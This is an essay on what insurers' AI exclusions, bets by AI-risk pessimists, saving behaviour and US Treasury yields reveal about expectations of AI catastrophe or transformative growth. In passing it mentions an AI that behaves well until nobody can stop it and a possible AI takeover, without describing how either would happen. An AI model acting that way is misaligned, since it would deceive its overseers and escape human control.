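The Geneva Association calls its own ratings "inherently subjective", and its rating for average loss looks especially debatable. CSIS supports that rating with losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a false statement by an Air Canada chatbot, to $1.5 billion, in Anthropic's copyright settlement. These examples differ in kind. CSIS attributes them all to AI systems that confidently generate false content, but one is a $25 million fraud in which criminals used a deepfake, and the Anthropic case was about copyright. Motor insurers would also see an enormous range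 if they grouped scratched doors with fatal crashes. The range may narrow once insurers sort AI losses by type.

Information asymmetry looks like a more solid problem. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, cited by CSIS, respondents relied mostly on opinion because insurers collected little data on how customers used AI. This lack of information leads to *adverse selection*, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. The Geneva Association found signs of this in a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. Those whose firms had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in cover.

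In the same survey, more than 90% of respondents said they would value cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The Geneva Association itself found that willingness surprisingly high and advised caution. Respondents did not have to buy a policy, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would actually pay.

Insurers may exclude a technology that isn't especially harmful if its risks are hard to predict. The Geneva Association considers older, narrower AI, which makes predictions or sorts data, relatively insurable because its risks are easier to predict and the law on it is clearer. A narrow system can still hurt people badly, but insurers have a better idea of how often it will fail.

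### What an exclusion is evidence of

An insurer might exclude AI because it thinks the technology is dangerous, because it doesn't know what the losses will be, because it has noticed the growing number of lawsuits, or because it wants to keep its options open. Several of these reasons may apply at once, but the details of the policies help to tell them apart.

An insurer that feared great physical harm from AI would want to exclude bodily injury and property damage, as two of ISO's forms do. The third form leaves those covered and excludes only "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. An insurer that chose this form would be worried about what a chatbot might write rather than about physical harm.

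Since October 2024, the insurer AXA XL has sold an addition to its cyber policy that covers some generative AI losses, including those from poisoned training data. It covers firms that build or run their own models, but not firms that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Lack of information seems to explain this exclusion better than fear of the technology as the main motive. An insurer can inspect a model that its customer controls but not one that another company controls, and firms that build models are at least as exposed to the technology as firms that use them.

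Lawsuits give insurers a more immediate reason for caution. According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the number of American suits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The count started from a small base, before ChatGPT existed, but it rose by 137% in the final year alone. Most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors, according to McMullin. Berkley's phrase "actual or alleged use" is also consistent with a fear of litigation, since it would let the company refuse a claim even if AI turned out to have played no part.

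AIG seems to have filed to get the option of excluding AI, rather than because it had decided to do so. Lam said that insurers appreciated the "additional underwriting flexibility", as one would expect if they were still undecided.

Ignorance of the risks, litigation, and insurers' wish to have the option of excluding AI would be enough to produce most of these filings even if AI never caused unusual harm. A filing is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but decent evidence that the insurer can't yet set a price for covering it.

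Insurers' exclusions are even weaker evidence about the largest risks, such as the loss of control Christiano describes. Policies usually cap what an insurer pays, and it can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that bankrupts it is equally bad for it whether the damage is $100 billion or the end of civilisation. Insurers know a lot about lawsuits and have a large stake in them, but they have no special knowledge of whether AI will escape human control, and an exclusion wouldn't help them if it did.

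### Insurers that sell AI cover

Some insurers are instead offering cover for AI. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re agrees on an accuracy target with the customer for one system, and pays if the system falls short.

Several newer firms sell only AI cover. Armilla insures against false or inaccurate outputs and poor performance, up to $25 million per customer. Testudo, which launched its policy in January 2026, covers lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million per customer. CSIS puts the maximum payout for such specialist products at $25 million to $50 million.

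A company that sells cover reveals more than one that files for an exclusion, because the seller will lose money if it has badly underestimated the risk. Munich Re's policy is the best evidence among the policies on sale, since it is based on measurements of a named system. But it shows only that Munich Re thinks it can predict how that system will perform, which is little evidence about AI in general.

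A policy with a $50 million limit shows that the insurer thinks it can survive a $50 million claim, but it is no evidence about a $5 billion disaster. The seller may not bear the loss, either. Armilla, for example, sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, who bear much of the risk.

When nobody knows the true cost of a risk, the insurer that underestimates it most will offer the lowest price and win the most customers. Cheap AI cover would therefore show only that at least one insurer was optimistic. Something similar may have happened with cyber insurance. The news site Semafor reports that a lack of historical data led to massive losses there in the 2010s.

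The sellers' statements about the market also deserve some caution. Trout argues that exclusions create opportunities for firms such as AIUC, his employer. In a July report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC said that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that didn't mention AI, and that nobody had priced for it. That may well be correct, but AIUC gains customers if companies worry that their existing policies won't pay.

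Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some British insurers were adding language that expressly covers AI, while American insurers remained focused on exclusions. Businesses in both countries use much the same models. If the exclusions came from private knowledge that those models are dangerous, British insurers should have been just as keen to exclude AI.

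The law differs much more than the technology does. British law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, so an injured person generally has to prove negligence, which is hard because nobody has settled what reasonable care with AI means. That probably makes insurers less afraid of British claims. British insurers do worry about AI, though they evidently still cover it. According to CSIS, boards at Lloyd's rank it second only to geopolitics among their risks.

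### How much cover OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance. OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through Aon, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by CSIS, though a second person familiar with the policy told the newspaper the figure was much lower. Either amount is small compared with the multibillion-dollar claims that AI companies face.

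Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can organise a company's savings for future losses, but it doesn't bring in an outsider willing to risk money on the company's safety.

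When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, it warned in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

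*Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026) quotes the head of cyber insurance at Liberty, who called the warning "a signal". It is a poor signal in Spence's sense, because lawyers would want it in the prospectus whether they thought a catastrophe likely or merely conceivable. Investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, but they have little to complain about if it lists a risk that never materialises. The same applies to the filing's more dramatic warning of existential risk, described in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

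The unpaid part of the settlement is firmer evidence because Anthropic has to find that money itself, but it is evidence about the cost of copyright suits. Insurers would be reluctant to offer billions of dollars of cover to a young company facing large claims even if its product were perfectly safe.

The AI companies' own contracts are also informative, because nobody knows the models better than these companies do. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at that customer's fees from the previous twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms. If developers were certain that their models were safe, they could promise more at little expected cost and win customers by doing so. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google do promise to protect customers from intellectual property claims, which insurers find alarming. The developers may know enough about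 their models to judge that risk, or they may have found that customers wouldn't sign without the promise.

### Earlier refusals

Insurers have turned away from new technologies before, and their record doesn't support a simple rule that whatever they refuse is dangerous.

Nuclear power is the closest match to the last row of the numerical example. In the 1950s private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to covering the industry's largest losses, and it has since extended the act to 2065. The insurers were right that a disaster was possible, as Chernobyl and Fukushima later showed. But no American commercial reactor has had an accident on that scale, so their refusal was a poor guide to how often one would happen.

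CSIS points out that the comparison with AI is imperfect. The United States has about a hundred reactors at known sites, overseen by one federal agency, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. A defect in one model could cause losses in thousands of places at once, and it might be hard to establish that the losses had the same cause.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. If insurers agreed to sell it, their prices would be much better evidence of AI risk than exclusions, which give outsiders no number to work with. To set a price, an insurer must estimate how likely a loss is, and it would change the price as it learned more.

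Most people in the industry prefer to compare AI with cyber risk. Insurers first sold narrow cyber policies in the late 1990s, then spent the 2000s and 2010s removing computer-related losses from their ordinary policies while specialists built a separate market. Insurers used data from large breaches between 2013 and 2017, at companies including Target and Equifax, to set prices. Cyber insurance now brings in several billion dollars a year in the United States. The exclusions turned out to be a step in creating a new product rather than a sign that computers were too dangerous for businesses to use.

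Still, insurers may not have come to understand cyber risk well. CSIS cites a 2025 study by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and made only shallow checks on their customers' security. If AI follows the same path, policies may become easy to buy well before insurers know how dangerous AI is, which would make insurers' return to the market as hard to interpret as their departure.

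CSIS argues that AI losses would be more closely linked than cyber losses, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. This probably overstates the difference. CSIS itself illustrates linked losses with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a fault in one company's software hit many businesses at once. Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty explains in Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* that cyber insurers already depend on a small number of cloud and technology companies. They still sell cover, within limits, so linked losses don't make a market impossible.

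Exclusions for electromagnetic fields suggest that an exclusion clause isn't proof of harm. Some liability policies exclude illness from the fields around power lines, mobile phones and similar equipment. Campaigners against mobile masts cite these clauses as proof that the fields are harmful, reasoning that insurers wouldn't bother to exclude something harmless. But a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phone use and brain cancer.

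Insurers can have good reason to exclude illness from radio waves without any secret knowledge of the risk. Insurers had learned from asbestos that claims for a slow-developing illness can arrive decades after they sell the policy, and in numbers that nobody planned for. Few customers care whether their policy covers illness from radio waves, so the insurer loses almost no business by excluding it. Even a one in a thousand chance of heavy claims may therefore justify the exclusion.

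Filing AI exclusions in 2025 and 2026 has so far cost large insurers almost nothing. Using an exclusion will probably cost an insurer more, because many customers want AI cover and can now look for it at CFC or AIUC. If large insurers kept their exclusions through several rounds of renewals while losing customers to rivals, that would be a costly signal that they expected losses no affordable premium could cover.

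## Whether people who warn of catastrophe should bet against the market

The economist Tyler Cowen asks people who warn of AI catastrophe whether they have bet on a fall in share prices. If they haven't, he takes that as a sign that they don't quite believe their own warnings. An investor who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to make such a bet, since they wouldn't live to spend the winnings, but Cowen thinks this is a poor excuse.

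Cowen was asking this question before he applied it to AI. In a Bloomberg column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *But are you short the market?* (2022), he put it to Americans who thought their country might fall apart. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he put it to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. He restated it in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, after the writer Tom Chivers had rejected the idea. Chivers expected AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea, with some risk that it kills everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Cowen's argument is roughly this:

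1. If AI is going to cause a disaster, share prices will fall at some point.
2. People who expect the disaster could profit from that fall, or protect themselves against it, at modest cost.
3. Few if any of them have done so.
4. So, deep down, they don't expect things to be that bad.

### Short sales and put options

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. Someone who sells a borrowed share at $100 and buys it back at $40 makes $60, minus fees. If the price rises to $300 instead, the seller loses $200, and the potential loss has no limit. The broker demands more collateral as the price rises, and closes the position if the seller can't provide it. A boom could therefore ruin a short seller who was right about the crash that followed.

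A *put option* is the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date. Suppose a share index is at $100, and a one-year put with a strike price of $70 costs $1. If the index falls to $40, the owner can buy at $40 and sell at $70, for a gain of $30 before the cost of the put. If the index never falls below $70, the put expires worthless, but the owner loses only the $1. Cowen recommends puts like this one, with a strike price far below the current price. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 on them each year, without borrowing, and keeping the rest of one's money in shares.

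Imagine a pessimist who follows this advice and spends $5,000 a year, always on puts with a strike price 30% below the current index and a cost of 1% of it. Her friend instead sells $5,000 of the index short at the start. The results depend on how the disaster arrives:

| Future | Her puts cost | Her puts pay | Her friend's short sale | Time to spend the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden extinction: the index reaches $130 in the third year, and then everyone dies without warning | $15,000 | nothing | down $1,500 | none |
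| Visible decline: AI accidents frighten investors in the third year, the index falls from $100 to $40, and the disaster comes two years later | $15,000 | $150,000 | up $3,000 | two years |
| Boom: the index reaches $300 after five years, and the disaster comes before it can fall | $25,000 | nothing | down $10,000 | none |

The puts pay out in time only in the visible decline, although they could also do so in a boom that ended in a panic, if the panic came early enough for her to spend the money. This is possible because she buys new puts each year, so their strike price rises with the index.

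### Who has to notice the danger

Cowen's case depends on that panic. In 2024 he wrote that prices would fall "once people recognize doom might be coming", rather than when it arrives. That is plausible because people who expect to die soon have less reason to hold shares for their old age. Some economists apply similar reasoning to bond prices. In 2026 Cowen added that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios have "intermediate points" at which the owner of a put could cash in.

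This lets him answer most of the usual replies. He tells people who say they don't know when the disaster will come to buy puts every year and treat any money lost as an insurance premium. Someone who fears being forced to close a short position at a loss can buy puts instead, and someone who expects a boom can own shares as well as puts. He tells those who say they don't understand finance that an AI powerful enough to destroy the world could surely explain how to bet against the market.

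His answers on timing, forced losses and booms are good, but he is less convincing on the objection that a bettor who dies can't collect. A put pays off for a pessimist only if enough other investors come to share her fear while she can still use the money. People who worry about an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it have no reason to expect prices to fall first. Cowen included this reply in his 2024 list of bad ones but did not explain what was wrong with it.

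He also argues that the case for buying puts is stronger if markets are bad at pricing this kind of risk. That is true if investors are slow to notice the danger, but if they never notice it, the cheap puts will expire worthless.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a theoretical study of how advanced AI might turn out, gives Cowen some support because it finds that doom could come some time after an AI takeover. But it isn't clear that anyone could sell a put, or spend the proceeds, once AI was in control, so the pessimist needs prices to fall before the takeover.

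The put in the example costs $1 and pays $30 in such a crash. If the risk of ordinary crashes, such as the one in 2008, justifies half of the cost, the put breaks even when the probability of an AI crash is about 1.7% a year. Christiano's September estimate of a 15% risk of losing control within three years is a little over 5% a year. Someone who shared it would make money on average if about a third of those disasters began with an early market crash of that size. Crashes caused by AI scares that turned out to be harmless would count too. Someone just as worried who thought only a tenth of the disasters would begin that way would lose money on average.

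People often buy insurance that loses money on average, because they would need the payout badly. Universa Investments, a hedge fund, offers protection against market crashes, which its co-founder Mark Spitznagel described to Fortune (2024) as a kind of "insurance policy". This supports Cowen's argument. In a visible decline, the pessimist might have lost her job and much of her savings, and might want money to campaign against the danger. Buying puts could therefore make sense for her even if the odds were somewhat against her.

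Cowen's claim that few pessimists have bet against the market is only his impression, since people don't usually publish their trades. In 2024 he named one exception, the writer Aella, whom he believed to be "in essence" short. He is probably right about most pessimists, but they may just be following standard advice. Kaissar (2021), in *Long and the short of it*, points out that ordinary investors can easily short funds or trade options through an app, but advises against it because the market tends to rise over time.

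### Pessimists who buy AI shares

Many people who worry about AI have bet on it rather than against it. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) writes that most of the investment advice he has received from people concerned about AI safety was bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He explains that they believe AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone. The first belief matters more to an investor, so the opposing view in investment terms is that AI is a bubble. He finds it "a little embarrassing" that their advice is so hard to tell apart from an optimist's.

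Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, gives a formal reason for a worried person to own AI shares. Chen works at the US Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper to his specification. In his main example, a breakthrough in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household ends up 25% poorer. The dividends of AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by 20%. AI shares are therefore partial insurance against losing one's livelihood to AI. The possibility of extinction makes them less valuable, because nobody would be left to receive the dividends.

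Cowen doesn't accept share purchases as evidence of belief. He calls them "easy bets" because shares tend to earn a normal return even if the buyer's theory is wrong. He has a point about Nvidia, which plenty of people bought without expecting anything dramatic from AI. But Yglesias also knows safety advocates who recommend call options on index funds, which give the holder the right to buy at a fixed price. The options they recommend have strike prices far above the current price, so they expire worthless unless the market rises sharply. They are about as risky as Cowen's puts, so buying them is decent evidence that someone expects a boom, but not that they expect a catastrophe afterwards.

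### Bets that pay the pessimist in advance

Someone who bets on the end of the world can't collect if they win, so the economist Bryan Caplan, as the optimist, paid first. In January 2017 he sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so Caplan would win even if a disaster killed most of humanity.

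If interest is ignored, Yudkowsky breaks even at a 50% chance of doom, since he would then have an even chance of repaying $200, or $100 on average. But $200 in 2030 is worth less than $200 in 2017. If *p* is the chance of doom and *r* is the annual interest rate after inflation, he breaks even when

100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)^13

| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even chance of doom by 2030 |
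| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

The bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky put the risk above 35%, or that Caplan put it below. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 in 2030 instead of $200. He would owe nothing under either deal if the world ended, so the bank loan would have been better for him whatever he thought the risk was. The risk also makes no difference for Caplan if he would otherwise have saved the money, because the end of the world would make his savings as worthless as Yudkowsky's debt to him. Caplan recognised this, and called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

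Yudkowsky's motives make the bet even harder to interpret. He wrote in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he had half-jokingly suggested that Caplan bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view of his own.

Critics of these bets have a more basic objection. If the pessimist is right, he has only a short time to enjoy the money. If he spends it, the optimist has to worry about being repaid. If he sets money aside for the repayment, he gains nothing from being paid early. At 2% interest, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside about $155 in 2017 to be sure of having $200 in 2030, which is more than the $100 he received.

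This is a serious problem for a large bet, but not for a bet of $100, which Yudkowsky can repay out of his income in 2030. A bet that small reveals little, however, because anyone can afford to lose it. A larger bet would reveal more, but it would require collateral, which defeats the purpose of paying the pessimist first.

Some have suggested that pessimists instead bet that governments will pass protective laws, such as a ban on new data centres. If the law passes, the pessimist wins money in a world where she is more likely to live to spend it. But this makes her bet a poor guide to her beliefs. She might accept bad odds because money would be more useful to her if the law passed, and an observer could easily mistake that for confidence that it will pass.

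*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes Caplan's second such bet, made in 2026. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030. Doubling in under four years implies an interest rate of at least 19% above inflation, far more than the rate on most secured loans. Colbourn's bet is therefore better evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's. Still, $250 is a small amount to pay to show publicly how worried you are, and someone who thought the risk was only moderate might willingly pay it.

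Other bets avoid the problem because they are about events that would happen while everyone was still alive. Caplan describes one in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. He gets $5,000 if the economy changes dramatically enough in either direction by the end of 2044.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a much larger bet, on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has written about the risks of AI, and two others staked $60,000 that it will. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, the first group breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. The real break-even chance is probably a little higher, because the winnings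 would be worth less to them in a world where most people were already much richer. MacAskill's $10,000 share is reasonably good evidence that he takes explosive growth seriously, but it doesn't show how dangerous he thinks it would be.

### Borrowing, saving and moving away

Caplan also argues that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing this. The blog post *Betting on bad futures* treats it as a general rule that people bet on the end of the world by borrowing and against it by lending.

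Heavy borrowing makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. Suppose a person puts the risk at 5% a year and can borrow $100 for a year at 10% interest. She has a 95% chance of having to repay $110, so she expects to repay $104.50, which is still more than she borrowed. Because the risk lowers the expected cost of the loan, she should perhaps spend a little more and save a little less, but outsiders would find that hard to notice.

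Some evidence suggests that fear of catastrophe affects saving. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. It found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. These people may not have made the kind of trades Cowen has in mind, but their fear seems to have influenced what they did with their money.

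*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* reports a suspiciously large effect. Across 20 wealthy countries in the early 1980s, the private saving rate was 4.1 points lower for every ten percentage points more of the population who thought a world war likely. Even if a tenth of the population stopped saving completely, an average saving rate of 10% would fall by only about one point. Something else about the more fearful countries may explain much of the difference.

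People can also save less for retirement for ordinary reasons, or because of a different fear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he wasn't putting money into his 401(k), an American retirement account. He wanted to be financially prepared for a disaster such as a war involving AI, and wasn't acting on an expectation that he would be dead. Someone who knew only that he wasn't contributing might equally conclude that he was short of cash.

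Changing career is a bigger sacrifice. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to work on AI safety for much less money probably believes that the problem is serious. But the new job may also be more interesting or bring more status among friends, and some safety jobs pay very well. Resigning from an AI company raises similar questions. Moving to a remote farm would make sense for someone who expected a war or a pandemic, but it offers no protection from an AI that kills everyone, and people also do it because they like the countryside.

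Buying puts is not necessarily a clearer test than these acts, because investors buy them for many reasons. When AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, investors bought puts to protect their earlier gains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*. Cowen conceded in 2022 that people who short the whole market often just think prices are too high.

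For most people, then, not betting against the market is almost no evidence of insincerity. Suppose 5% of sincere pessimists and 2% of insincere ones would buy puts. The other sincere pessimists expect a boom or sudden extinction, or never trade options. The likelihood ratio for not buying is 95/98, or 0.97, so an observer who was 80% sure that a pessimist was sincere should still be about 80% sure after learning that she owns no puts.

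Cowen's question is a much better test of sincerity for a professional options trader who publicly predicts that AI accidents will crash the market within two years. Suppose 60% of sincere traders who made this prediction would buy puts, but only 10% of insincere ones would. Not buying puts then has a likelihood ratio of 40/90, or 0.44, for sincerity, and the observer's confidence that the trader is sincere should fall from 80% to 64%.

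## Long-term interest rates and expectations of transformative AI

Some economists use long-term interest rates to infer how seriously investors take *transformative AI*, meaning AI that greatly changes living standards or threatens human survival. If tens of millions of people saved less for retirement because they were worried about such AI, lenders would have less money to offer and interest rates would rise. US government bonds (Treasuries) suit this purpose because their market is far too large for one enthusiast to set the price, and because they pay the same whether or not AI companies make a profit.

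### Why both riches and extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the argument in a January 2023 blog post, *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all public information). People save because they expect money to be useful later. They have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, which pushes up the *real interest rate* (the rate after inflation). Share prices are less useful as evidence because a high price for AI shares could reflect hopes of a boom but not a fear of extinction.

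As a formula, the argument is roughly

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − p

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (how much people prefer to have things sooner), *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *g* is the expected yearly growth in what people consume. The aversion term, *γ*, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. The last term, *p*, is for precaution, since people who are unsure about the future save more in case it goes badly.

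With impatience of 1% and *γ* equal to 1, the formula gives these rates:

| What investors expect | Impatience | Extinction risk | Growth | Precaution | Real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 2% a year | 1% | 0 | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 1% | 0 | 10% | 0 | 11% |
| Growth of 2%, with a 5% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 5% | 2% | 0 | 8% |
| An even chance of 2% or 10% growth for 30 years | 1% | 0 | 6% on average | −2% | 5% |

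In the second row, an investor will be about 10% richer next year, and an extra dollar will be worth about 10% less to her then, so she wants 10% more back, plus 1% for waiting. In the third row, a lender has a 5% chance of dying before being repaid, so he wants about 5% extra.

The last row shows how much uncertainty can hold the rate down. The investor will need her savings most if growth stays at 2%, so that possibility affects her decision more than its 50% probability suggests. The 30-year rate could therefore be only two points above normal even if investors took the possibility of 10% growth quite seriously.

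### The 2023 conclusion and the rates of 2026

Chow and colleagues applied a fuller version of this formula to forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving at 2% until 2030, rising to 4% after 2036. They assumed that its arrival would bring a 15% chance of human extinction and an 85% chance of 30% annual growth. The model implies a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9% if investors believed these forecasts and assumptions, and 2.8% if they ruled out transformative AI. The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Because the model overestimates rates even without AI, the difference of about three percentage points between the two estimates is more informative than either estimate alone.

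The gap depends much more on when AI arrives than on whether it is dangerous. Raising the chance of extinction from zero to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 raised the rate by 6.5 points, and a 50% chance by 2027 raised it by 13.

They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, and that interest rates didn't seem to imply it was especially likely even within 30 to 50. If the markets were wrong, anyone who recognized this could profit by borrowing at low rates or by betting that rates would rise. A later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), kept the central claim that both good and bad AI outcomes would raise rates.

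The blog post also mentions that Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds. That is fairly good evidence of what he believed, because he would lose money on the bet if rates fell. But people also bet against these bonds because they fear inflation or government debt.

Chow and colleagues cite the Challenger and lithium share prices to support their trust in markets, but both are weaker evidence than they suggest. Their own data on the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia are more relevant. In those countries, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth over the following decade or two. This evidence is also limited, because the periods overlap and none included growth anywhere near 10%.

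Real rates have risen since then. The ten-year American rate was also 1.6% at the end of 2022. It had reached 2.63% by November 6, 2026 and 2.92% ten days later, according to *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%* (EconoTimes, 2026). *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports a rate of 2.95% in early December. (TIPS are Treasuries whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is a real rate.) If the 30-year rate had risen by as much, and AI were the only cause, the 2023 model would put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at a little over 20%.

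AI is not the only cause of the rise in long-term rates. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was in real rates, so expected inflation isn't the main cause. But the Federal Reserve raised its own interest rate that September for the first time since 2023. *Real yield at US ten-year TIPS auction hits highest since 2008* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site JRJ, also cites the tariffs of April 2025, the conflict with Iran in March 2026, and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. AI wrote that article from other data, so its account of causes needs some caution. Companies that borrow to build data centres could also push rates up, even if nobody involved expects AI to transform the economy.

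Halperin doesn't seem to have treated the earlier part of the rise as a sign that investors had changed their minds. In an interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

Because so many things affect the level of rates, it may be easier to learn from how rates move when investors receive news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) is an event study of these movements around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

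Treasury yields fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so investors had become keener to hold Treasuries. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) and corporate bonds fell too.

An average fall of 0.1 points could easily be chance, since the ten-year real rate rose by almost three times that amount in ten days in November 2026. Andrews and Farboodi tested this possibility in two main ways. First, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checked how often yields moved as much around those dates. This assumes that laboratories choose their release dates more or less at random within a year. The second test avoids that assumption by keeping the real dates and shifting the record of yields backwards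 or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This requires a long stretch of data after each release, so they left out releases after early July 2025.

They also used Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Its users predict when someone will first demonstrate a general AI system, which must be able to pass a demanding conversation test, control a robot and answer hard questions. The typical predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

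The table gives the probability of seeing movements at least this large if releases had no effect on yields. The figures are adjusted for testing many bonds at once. Researchers usually count anything below 0.05 as significant.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
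| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence that yields fell is good for releases that brought forecasts forward, at least over the shorter period. In a separate test, yields tended to fall more the further a release brought the forecast forward. For ten-year TIPS, the rank correlation was 0.61 over the shorter period (1 would be a perfect match in ranking) but only 0.22 over the longer one, which could easily be chance. The evidence that yields fell around releases is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stayed down.

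To test other explanations, Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, and compared the release dates with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions. The pattern held. Removing any one release made little difference. When they removed certain sets of two or three, yields still fell, but the result was no longer statistically significant.

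Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which is a little hard to explain. Some outsiders see models early, but METR, a group that tests AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did. Traders may have heard rumours before that, or something unrelated to AI may have started some of the falls.

### Why the direction is a puzzle

Interest rates fell on news of faster AI progress, and they fell most when the news was good. The formula implies that rates should have risen, because such news should raise expected growth, the risk of extinction, or both.

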